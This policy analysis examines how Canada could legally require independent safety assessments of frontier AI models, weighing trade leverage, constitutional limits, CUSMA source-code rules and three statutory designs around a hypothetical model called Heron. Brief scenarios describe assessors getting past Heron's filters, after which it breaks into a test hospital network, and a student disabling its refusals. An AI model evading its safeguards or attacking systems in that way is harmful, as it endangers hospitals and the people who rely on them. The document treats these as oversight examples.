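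The wait would be longest if Canadian assessors could not start until a model was already on sale elsewhere, which could easily happen. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that even Britain's AISI might not get the two companies' new models to test. If Canada then insisted on 20 business days of its own tests, Canadians would get each model about a month late. Accepting a good assessment from another country would avoid most of that delay.

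Late access could also make Canadians less safe. A new model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both hackers and the people who defend against them. If it went on sale everywhere except Canada, a gang abroad could use it to attack a Winnipeg hospital whose security team could not yet use it.

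## Whether Canada could bind developers based abroad

Since 1931, Parliament has been able to legislate about conduct in other countries, so it could order a Californian company to have a model assessed before training it in Texas. Enforcing the order would be much harder, because Canadian inspectors cannot enter a Texan data centre and American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines.

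In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Within six months, a federal court in California blocked the order's enforcement in the United States. The order still bound Google in Canada, where it has offices, staff and customers. The table shows how the same limits would affect a law that covered Heron, the hypothetical Californian model.

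| Activity | Could Canada require an assessment first? | Could it enforce the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to Heron in Canada | Yes | Mostly, through Canadian assets, resellers and customers |
| Use by a federal department | Yes, as a term of the contract | Yes, by refusing to buy |
| Training in a Canadian data centre | Yes | Yes, but the company could train elsewhere |
| Training in Texas | On paper | Only by threatening its Canadian sales |
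| Internal use in California | On paper | Only by threatening its Canadian sales |
| Downloading weights published abroad | Yes | Hardly at all |

Canada could bar a company from selling a model to Canadians unless an outsider had checked the company's security before training. The company could still train Heron without the check, but it could not sell it in Canada. Canada could not bring the company under Canadian law by making it run Heron on computers in Canada, because the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, as published by Global Affairs Canada, forbids that as a condition of doing business.

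Requiring assessment through government purchasing would be easier. Federal departments would not need a new statute to refuse to buy unassessed models, and ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a trade association's guide, notes that the agreement's digital chapter does not cover government procurement. But a developer that cared little about government contracts could ignore the condition.

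### What the Canadian market is worth

No frontier developer is known to publish its Canadian revenue, but usage figures give a rough idea of it. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Canada used Claude 2.9 times as much as expected from its working-age population. Canada has roughly 0.7% of the working-age people in the countries where Claude was available, so Canadians accounted for about 2% of its use, which is also about Canada's share of world economic output.

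A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might therefore earn $400 million in Canada. Suppose a quarter of that, $100 million, is left after the cost of serving Canadian customers. Paying for six assessments a year at $1 million each would still leave $94 million. But if Canada demanded changes that delayed a model worldwide, and the delay cost the developer 2% of its annual revenue, it would lose $400 million by complying and only $100 million by leaving. On these assumptions, Canada has enough leverage to get a model tested but not enough to delay it worldwide.

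Larger fines would not necessarily help. A penalty of 3% of global revenue, the maximum for some breaches of Bill C-34, would be $600 million for this developer, more than all its Canadian sales. A company that expected such a fine might leave the Canadian market before it broke the law.

Canada's Online News Act required large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, while Google agreed that November to pay $100 million a year. Meta could drop news and keep its Canadian users, so it lost little by refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to stop selling their main product in Canada, but they could keep selling last year's model there and withhold only the new one.

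If Heron's developer did that, the Canadian regulator would get no assessment, because the company would have no reason to apply for one. A threat to keep an unassessed model out of Canada works best when a rival that has complied offers a close substitute.

Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, argue that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow its rules. By contrast, they argue, a company that stays out of the European Union loses access to 450 million people. Canada has about 41 million. They are right that Canada could not set the world's standard, but a company might still accept a modest Canadian condition. Italy, whose economy is only slightly larger than Canada's, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023, though it was enforcing EU privacy law.

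### The digital services tax

The American government could also retaliate on a developer's behalf. Canada's digital services tax charged companies 3% of any digital revenue above $20 million a year that they earned from Canadian users, going back to 2022, according to Zawya. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Three days earlier, President Trump broke off trade talks, called the tax a "blatant attack" and promised a new tariff on Canadian goods.

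Canada gave way on the Sunday, when Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) announced the repeal "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement". The two governments resumed talks but missed their 21 July target for a deal. Parliament completed the repeal in March 2026.

The concession did not protect Canada for long. In July 2026 Trump announced 50% tariffs on $20 billion of Canadian goods, about 5% of the country's exports to the United States (Gillies, Wiseman and Kim (2026), in *Trump says US and Canada have a trade deal*). Talks collapsed in August, Canada imposed counter-tariffs, and the United States then banned some Canadian alcohol, dairy and vehicle products. Prime Minister Carney still told the Commons in September that he would not bring the tax back (ICPA). By 25 November both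 governments reported progress but had no deal, and American tariffs on Canadian cars were due to double to 50% in January (Percival (2026), in *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*).

This is strong evidence that American pressure can make Canada abandon a law that costs technology companies money, in this case within two days. But Canada does not always give in. Carney said he ended the August talks partly because American demands would have weakened Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language, although American officials dispute that account. The government accepted large tariffs rather than concede something it considered essential. Nobody knows whether it would do the same for AI safety.

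A safety assessment would also be harder to portray as an attack, because it would raise no money for Canada and the White House has itself persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. Washington would have more reason to object if Canada could delay American models or demand secret information about them.

Even a small risk of retaliation could cost more than the assessments. A 50% tariff on $20 billion of goods would come to $10 billion a year if trade stayed the same. If Canadians bore a quarter of that, a law that raised the chance of such a tariff by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $25 million a year. That is five times the $5 million compliance cost in the earlier example of a mandate.

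Other countries are less exposed to American trade pressure. Britain kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade agreement with Trump in May 2025. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, a far larger share than Britain does.

### Which federal power could support the law

A developer could also challenge the law in a Canadian court. The constitution divides powers between Parliament and the provinces, and a federal law that falls under none of Parliament's powers is invalid. No Canadian court has decided which of Parliament's powers covers frontier AI.

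Parliament's power over criminal law is probably the most secure constitutional basis. A law made under it needs a prohibition, a penalty and a purpose such as protecting public safety. Parliament could make it an offence to offer a frontier model in Canada without an independent assessment. The power can also support detailed regulation. The Supreme Court relied on it to uphold federal controls on toxic substances in 1997 and the licensing of gun owners in 2000. But in 2010 the court struck down several parts of a law on fertility treatment because it thought they regulated medical practice, which is a provincial matter. A law aimed at preventing mass casualties would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one that tried to regulate the AI industry in general.

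The trade and commerce power has two branches. One covers international and interprovincial trade, and AIDA's statement of purpose relied on it. This branch suits a model sold across a border, but not one that a company in Toronto uses only internally. The other branch covers trade in general, and the courts have been wary of letting Parliament use it to regulate a single industry. The Supreme Court rejected a federal takeover of securities regulation in 2011, but in 2018 it accepted a narrower scheme aimed at risks to the whole financial system. A law limited to catastrophic AI risk would look more like the 2018 scheme, though it would still apply to only a few companies in one industry.

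Parliament can also act on matters of national concern that the provinces cannot deal with effectively. The Supreme Court has applied this power to nuclear energy and, by six votes to three in 2021, to minimum prices for carbon emissions. Frontier AI is similar in that if one province let a dangerous model operate, the others could suffer. But judges apply this power sparingly because it permanently gives Parliament authority over the subject. The government would have to show that frontier models are a distinct subject and not simply part of every industry that uses AI.

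The Supreme Court's 2023 opinion on the Impact Assessment Act is the most useful guide to drafting such a law. The act required federal assessments of large projects such as mines and dams, and let ministers stop projects they did not consider in the public interest. The court found most of this scheme unconstitutional by five votes to two, because ministers could base a refusal on effects outside federal authority and because the act defined federal effects too broadly.

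The majority was concerned about the decision that followed an assessment, not about assessors gathering information on a wide range of effects. An AI assessor could therefore probably examine a wide range of a model's effects, but a regulator's power to block the model should depend on dangers within federal authority, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids that cross provincial borders. A power to refuse any model that was "not in the public interest" would invite a challenge, because the regulator might use it to block a model over lost jobs or teaching methods in schools.

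### Freedom of expression

The Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, which the Supreme Court defines as almost any non-violent activity that conveys meaning. Chatbots produce text, and researchers publish weights partly to share knowledge, so a developer would have a serious argument that an assessment law restricts expression. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights or replies count as expression.

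Canadian courts have started to apply the Charter to AI companies. In 2025 an Alberta judge ruled that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but that part of the law unjustifiably limited the company's freedom of expression. That part restricted how companies could use information people had made public online. Even if a court finds that Canadian law applies to a foreign developer, the developer could therefore still win a Charter challenge.

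But the government can justify a limit on expression if it serves an important purpose and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Preventing mass casualties would easily qualify. Requiring a short assessment of models that have shown dangerous abilities in testing would be much easier to defend than banning publication of the weights of any model trained above a compute threshold, since the ban would also stop harmless models. Requiring developers to publish the results would probably be defensible too. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld large health warnings on cigarette packets even though they limited the tobacco companies' expression.

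### What the trade agreement says about source code

CUSMA still applies, although the United States refused to extend it on 1 July 2026, which triggered annual reviews (Van Dyk (2026), in *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement stays in force until 2036 unless a country withdraws, which takes six months' notice (Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). As of 18 October, ICPA had found no legally effective change to the digital chapter.

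Article 19.16 of that chapter bars member countries from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person of another member country, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. Source code is the program text that engineers write. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, argues that the rule could impede AI regulation. Stuart Trew, who works there, told MPs that the rule makes access "difficult or potentially impossible", but added that nobody had tested it (testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca).

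Most of an assessment does not need source code. Canada could require developers to let assessors query the model with its filters off, read its reasoning, examine test logs and interview staff. It could also ask for the safety case and evidence of how well the company protects the model's weights.

It is less certain whether the article protects the weights, because the article does not mention them. A developer might argue that they contain an algorithm, which the agreement defines as "a defined sequence of steps". But Canada has the better argument, because the article protects an algorithm only if it is expressed in source code, and weights are numbers that training produces, not instructions that an engineer writes. Canada could avoid much of the dispute by letting assessors study the weights on the developer's own machines instead of demanding a copy.

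The programs that train the model, filter its replies and monitor its agents clearly have source code. Canada could not demand that code as a routine condition of sale, but the article allows a regulatory body to obtain it for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. If Heron had broken into a hospital, a regulator could demand the code for the monitoring system that missed the break-in. The regulator might also call its review of each new model a specific examination, but a developer could reply that a check required of every model is in effect a condition of sale.

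The wording also affects who can assess the code. The exception lets a regulator require a company to make code available "to the regulatory body", which may not include a private assessor unless the assessor is acting for the regulator. The Canadian AI Safety Institute might not qualify either, because it has no regulatory powers.

A separate article forbids less favourable treatment of another member's digital products. If Parliament set a revenue threshold that exempted Cohere and applied mainly to American companies, the United States could call it discrimination. A capability test that applied equally to all developers would be easier to defend. The agreement also has an exception for measures a country considers necessary for its essential security, which would suit a law about biological weapons better than one about chatbots in general. But Canada dropped its digital services tax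 without any ruling that the tax broke the agreement, so a good legal argument may not protect it from tariffs.

### Acting with other countries

Canada would have much more leverage as part of a group. Together with the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, it produces about 30% of the world's output, slightly more than the United States. If the developer's $20 billion in sales were spread in proportion to output, these countries would account for $6 billion in sales and, at the same margin, $1.5 billion after costs. The developer would then rather accept a delay costing it $400 million than lose all of these markets.

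The EU accounts for more than half of that output and can already restrict a model under its AI Act. Canada would add little to the EU's leverage but could gain a lot by acting with it, for example by agreeing to restrict a model when the European Commission did. Each country in such a coalition would be tempted to leave, however, because its own companies would get the new model while their competitors waited. The US government could also offer lower tariffs to whichever country left first.

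AI policy specialists discussed such a coalition at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, under rules that kept most speakers anonymous (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). One adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and thought Canada needed a coalition to gain any leverage. The adviser saw little meaningful follow-up to Carney's speech in Davos earlier that year, in which he urged middle powers to work together. Another participant said that employees of several frontier developers wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith, but this anonymous, second-hand remark is weak evidence of what the companies would accept.

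So far, the countries have mostly signed statements. The Call for Control and the Paris declaration give Canada potential partners, but they don't create a common regulator or an agreement to restrict a model together.

#### The G7 board and the British partnership

The "technology stability board" that Evan Solomon discussed with the G7 differs from a middle-power coalition because the United States belongs to the G7. American participation would give the board much better access to developers, but it would also make it hard for the board to do anything Washington opposed. According to The Canadian Press, Solomon also talked to other G20 countries about AI safety. Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency. The G20 also includes China, so a board created there could cover nearly all the leading developers if its members could agree on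 what it should do.

Canada's partnership with Britain is more modest but already exists. The two governments renewed it on 13 October, on terms set out in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). They will work on compatible standards, hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods, and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

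The partnership with Britain's AISI could help Canada considerably, because AISI has far more experience of testing frontier models. A Canadian official who had spent six months there would be much better at spotting a weak assessment. But the partnership cannot give Canada access to models that developers have withheld from Britain.

#### Accepting assessments from elsewhere

Stevenson and da Mota want Canada to coordinate other countries' rules instead of adding its own. Under mutual recognition, an assessment that satisfied one country would count in another. They worry mainly about small Canadian companies that sell abroad. 85% of Canada's technology firms have fewer than ten employees, and few can afford to comply with several sets of rules. Hardly any of these firms would need a frontier assessment, but mutual recognition works even better for large foreign developers. It would cut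 delay, reduce the chance that they withhold models and give the US government fewer grounds for complaint.

But recognising foreign assessments would help only if they were good, and neither Illinois's compliance audits nor the EU's voluntary code guarantees that. Canada would also need the full report, since a redacted public version might leave out the finding that mattered most to a Canadian power company. If another country weakened its rules, Canada's protection would weaken too, unless Canada could refuse assessments done under the new rules.

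### Without the United States and China

Sceptics reply that this changes little, because most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. A coalition could keep Heron off the market in 30 countries while its developer used it internally to build a more powerful successor. Thieves could still steal the weights in Texas, and a rival in China could publish a similar model for anyone to download. Only the government of the country where a company operates can reliably stop a training run. BetaKit reported in June that the United States had halted the release of an Anthropic model the week before, which no middle power has done.

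Carney seems to accept part of this. In June he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, and in November he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). If the main worry is that a developer will lose control of a model during training, the sceptics are right, and a Canadian law would be a poor substitute for action by the United States and China.

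Their argument is weaker for dangers that appear when people use a model. Canada cannot stop a gang abroad from buying Heron, but it can make the developer tell a Canadian regulator what Heron can do before selling it to Canadians. If assessors found that Heron was good at breaking a certain kind of hospital software, the regulator could warn the hospital in Winnipeg to fix that software. The warning would help even if every other country let the model go on sale unchanged.

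## How a Canadian statute could be written

To guarantee the Winnipeg hospital that kind of warning, Parliament would first have to decide what should happen after an assessment. A filing law would require a developer to obtain an independent assessment and send it to a regulator, but the developer could then sell the model whatever the assessors found. Under an approval regime, the developer could not sell the model until a public authority approved it. A liability shield would leave assessment optional but give developers some protection from lawsuits if their models passed.

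### Filing an assessment

A filing law would legally require the audit that companies promise under Canada's voluntary code. The Illinois law is the closest example, though its audits will check compliance rather than the model itself.

Parliament would have to say how thorough the assessment must be, or a developer could comply by paying for two days of tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general be assessed at level 1 of their assurance scale, and those closest to the state of the art at level 2. They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, if assessors examined Heron while it had no access to payment systems, their findings would lapse when the company connected it to a bank.

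The regulator would not have to judge whether a model was safe, so a small office could run the system. But a company could file a damning report and launch the model the same day. It would risk having banks and hospitals refuse to buy the model, and if someone later sued, it would struggle to argue that it had been careful after an assessor had warned it.

### Approval on the model of aircraft certification

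*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed AI approval regime, based mainly on how the American aviation regulator certifies new aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would submit the model's design, a training schedule, its security and safety measures, and predictions of the model's abilities at several points during training. If the model did far better than predicted, the regulator could pause training.

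While training continued, the company and the regulator would write a list of requirements for the model and a plan to test each one. The company would run the tests, and a board of officials and independent experts would check the results. The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the company which ones. An approval would state exactly how the company could deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal.

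Aircraft rules are far more precise than anything in AI safety. The power supply for an airliner's emergency lights, for example, must last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions as well as the standard rules. Salvador accepts that early AI requirements would have to rely more on general principles. Salvador also says the scheme's main difficulties include the lack of a complete list of requirements and the lack of reliable tests for them.

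The scheme also assumes that developers release a new generation of models every one or two years. Claude Opus 4.6 came out roughly 11 weeks after Opus 4.5. If a developer released models at that pace and each review took 20 weeks, the regulator would usually have two of that developer's models under review at once. It would need a shorter procedure for models that differed little from their predecessors.

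No government appears to have adopted the scheme. Salvador took the scheme's threshold from an American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Mark and Scher later drew on the scheme and concluded that American courts would probably allow an approval regime, but that Congress would first have to pass a law. The general idea has since gained a powerful supporter in Anthropic, which proposed letting the government block dangerous models.

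Salvador argues that a regulator able to order a recall is already an approval regulator "in all but name". That is partly right, because few companies would launch a product they expected to withdraw the next day. But the two powers have different effects when a model's safety is uncertain, and Amodei's and Tegmark's proposals differ in the same way. If Parliament added a stop-sale power to a filing law, such a model would stay on the market, whereas an approval regime would keep it off.

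### Protection from lawsuits

California's SB 813 began as a proposal for a liability shield. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. The bodies would have had to withdraw the certificate of any model that stopped meeting their requirements.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes civil immunity as the reward for certification. One of the CalMatters digests describes a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Someone injured by the model could overcome that presumption, but not immunity, with evidence of carelessness.

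California's legislators then removed the protection, which was the main reward for using verifiers. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

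A shield would appeal least to developers that expect a verifier to find serious problems. Suppose Heron's developer expects to pay $20 million in lawsuits and a certificate would halve that. It would pay $1 million for an assessment to save $10 million, but not if it suspected that the verifier would also demand $50 million of extra safeguards. The shield would also be worth little to a developer in the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

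Protecting certified developers from lawsuits would be a further difficulty in Canada, because most injury lawsuits fall under provincial law. Parliament has changed liability rules in some industries it regulates, including nuclear power, but its authority over frontier AI is less certain. Parliament could more safely offer these developers protection from federal penalties, though that would probably be worth less to them.

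### Heron's dates under two laws

Suppose either a filing law or an approval regime is in force in 2029. Heron's developer finishes training in early February and is ready to launch in the United States on 16 April. Under either law, the regulator chooses the assessor and collects the fee from the developer. The dates and deadlines are invented.

| Date in 2029 | Step | Filing law | Approval regime |
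|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Notice | The company says it plans to sell Heron in Canada | It also proposes a test for each requirement |
| 22 January | Choice of assessor | The regulator assigns a team, and the company can object only to a conflict of interest | The same |
| 12 February | Access | The team gets Heron with its filters on and off, test logs and interviews with staff | The regulator's own engineers get access too |
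| 9 April | Report | The team sends a draft to the company and the regulator | The same |
| 23 April | Reply | The company corrects factual errors and adds any objections | It can also offer new safeguards |
| 30 April | Final report | The company files the report and can start selling | The regulator has 30 days to decide |
| 30 May | Decision | None | The regulator approves Heron, refuses it or sets conditions |
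| 29 June | Last day to go to court | Not needed, unless the regulator has imposed a penalty | The company can challenge a refusal or a condition |

Canadians would get Heron two weeks after Americans under the filing law, and just over six weeks after them under the approval regime.

#### If the company disputes the findings

The assessors report that they got past Heron's filters in 6 of 40 attempts, and that Heron then broke into a copy of a hospital's network. The company replies that its monitoring would have caught a real attacker after the first attempt.

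Under the filing law, the regulator receives both accounts and the company starts selling on 30 April. The regulator can warn hospitals, but it doesn't have to decide who is right.

Under the approval regime, the regulator could have a second team repeat the 40 attempts with the monitoring switched on. If the result was still unclear, the company could change the model or ask to deploy it more narrowly, as in Salvador's scheme. Changing the model would mean repeating many of the tests, so the company would probably prefer a narrower deployment. The regulator might approve Heron on condition that only approved security firms could use it for hacking tasks for the first six months.

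If the regulator refused, the company could ask the Federal Court to review the decision. Judges would usually uphold a reasonable decision even if they would have made a different one. Parliament could instead create a full right of appeal, which would let judges decide questions of law for themselves. Either way, the statute should specify whether Heron stays off the market in the meantime, because the proceedings could easily last longer than the model's commercial life.

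#### If the regulator misses its deadline

The statute must also say what happens if 30 May passes without a decision. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a drug, and the drug could go on sale if the agency did nothing. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the market under this rule by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold.

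If a model is automatically approved when the regulator misses its deadline, an overworked regulator will let dangerous models through, but if the model is automatically refused, the regulator can block a harmless one without giving a reason. One compromise would be to give the company temporary permission when the regulator is late, unless the assessors have reported a serious danger that is still unresolved. In that case, the model would stay off the market, but the company could ask a court to order a decision.

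Some delays would not be the regulator's fault. If the company provided access two weeks late, the deadlines should move by two weeks. If the assessors had to stop testing after an accident, as Britain's AISI did for two months, the regulator should be able to appoint another team. Under the filing law, the company could file an incomplete report that stated clearly what the assessors had not tested, so that a slow assessor could not block a sale that the regulator had no power to stop.

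#### If a fault appears after release

On 14 August, a student in Halifax finds a simple way to switch off Heron's refusals. Under either law, the company would have to tell the regulator, perhaps within 72 hours. The assessors had assumed the refusals worked, so their findings would lapse.

Under the filing law, the company would have to get a new assessment but could keep selling Heron in the meantime. Under the approval regime, the regulator could suspend Heron's approval, and the company would then have to switch it off for Canadian customers. If a hospital relied on Heron, switching it off could do more harm than the fault, so the regulator should also be able to order a smaller step, such as disabling one feature. Salvador would generally let a company keep a model in use while retraining it to fix a fault, as long as the company told the regulator and repeated some of the tests.

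### Who would run the system

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would give the proposed Digital Safety Commission useful powers to inspect computer systems remotely with a warrant, hold private hearings to protect trade secrets and appoint any qualified person as an inspector. Parliament could also give it new duties through another act, so a law on frontier models would not need to set up a separate regulator.

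But the Commission does not exist yet. Global News reported that it should take 18 months to set up after the bill passes. If the bill passed in mid-2027, the Commission would open around the end of 2028. It would also have to enforce new privacy rules, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). Its first staff would probably know much more about social media than about models that can break out of test networks.

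The Commission's independence is also in dispute. The cabinet could remove members only for cause, but it would decide whether to renew their terms, which could last up to five years. The digital rights group OpenMedia has asked MPs to strengthen the Commission's independence (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Conservative MP Rachael Thomas sees "big questions" about how much authority the Commission would have (Collins (2026), in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*). Until the cabinet appointed two other members, the chairperson could exercise all the Commission's powers alone. A law on frontier models should prevent one person from approving or refusing a model before the other members are appointed.

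The Canadian AI Safety Institute has more of the right expertise, but it would need its own statute and a clear separation from the ministry that promotes Canadian AI companies. If it could punish developers, they might also speak less freely to its researchers. A new regulator, similar to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, would fit the work best but would probably take the longest to build.

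Parliament could instead give the institute a legal right to test models and have the Commission make and enforce decisions. If the Commission overruled the institute's advice, it would have to publish its reasons. This split would keep technical judgments with the people best able to make them, but two bodies would take longer to act than one and could blame each other for a mistake.

A liability shield would need less from the government, but someone would still have to supervise the verifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Canada already has a similar body for the accounting firms that audit public companies.

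### Clauses to settle

An approval regime needs a safety standard that a company can meet and a court can understand. "Acceptably safe" is too vague, so Parliament could name the dangers and let the regulator set the tests. For example, the statute could require a developer to show that its model would not give a novice substantially more help with a mass-casualty weapon than products already on sale in Canada.

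That comparison doesn't require proof of perfect safety, but it has a loophole. If each of ten successive models gave 10% more help than the last, each might pass, and the tenth would give about 2.6 times as much help as the original product. Parliament could close the loophole by comparing every model with the products on sale on a fixed date. A filing law could require the assessors to say whether a model meets the same standard.

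Assessors and officials would learn things that criminals could use. Bill C-34 lets companies designate trade secrets as confidential, but lets the Commission disclose them when that is in the public interest. An official who leaked them would face a fine of at most $5,000 for a first offence, which is far too low when the information could help someone steal a frontier model's weights. A law on frontier models should set a heavier penalty and apply it to private assessors too.

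The bill treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so even a small daily penalty would add up quickly. A company can avoid a penalty by showing that it took proper care. This defence makes sense when a company submits a document late because of an honest mistake, but it should not excuse selling a model with no assessment. Hiding test results from an assessor should carry one of the heaviest penalties.

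Employees often know what a company has hidden. Under Bill C-34, an employee who contacts the Commission can ask it to keep their identity secret, but the bill does not stop an employer who identifies them from firing them. The Criminal Code protects some employees who report offences to the authorities, but not every dangerous practice is an offence. Canada would also struggle to get an engineer in San Francisco reinstated. It could still penalise the company for retaliating, and require it to let employees speak freely to assessors as a condition of selling the model in Canada.

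Parliament could let foreign assessments count by adapting a clause in SB 813 that accepts an existing audit if it meets the state's requirements. It could also give the regulator the right to see the full report and reject it. If Britain's AISI had already tested Heron thoroughly, the Canadian team might need to check only the filters and any later changes.

Finally, the statute needs a date for review. Bill C-34 requires a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and then every five years. Models will change too much in three years for that to be enough, so the regulator should review its tests and thresholds at least once a year. Parliament could also make the law expire unless members vote to renew it. That would remove a law that had stopped working, but would also give opponents a regular chance to end one that worked.

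### Gaps and objections

The table assumes that all three laws cover foreign models sold in Canada and that the filing law includes no power to stop sales.

| | Filing law | Approval regime | Liability shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaps in present law** | | | |
| No duty to get an independent assessment | Closed | Closed | Open, because assessment is optional |
| Government cannot examine unreleased models without consent | Partly closed, through the assessor's report | Closed | Open |
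| Nobody can stop a release on safety grounds | Open | Closed within Canada | Open |
| No duty to report a dangerous fault | Closed | Closed | Closed only for certified models |
| No check on internal use abroad | Open, except as a condition of later sales | The same | Open |
| **Objections** | | | |
| Tests cannot prove that a model is safe | Weak, if the report states its limits | Strong, if approval requires proof | Strong, because a pass brings legal protection |
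| People may trust the result too much | Some risk | High risk, because approval looks official | High risk, especially if verifiers compete for customers |
| Canadians wait longer for new models | About two weeks for Heron | About six weeks for Heron | No required wait |
| Developers may keep models out of Canada | Some risk | Higher risk | Little risk |
| The regulator may lack expertise | Less serious, because it makes few decisions | Very serious | Serious, because it must supervise the verifiers |
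| Nobody can recall published weights | Remains | Remains, though the regulator can refuse permission to publish | Remains |
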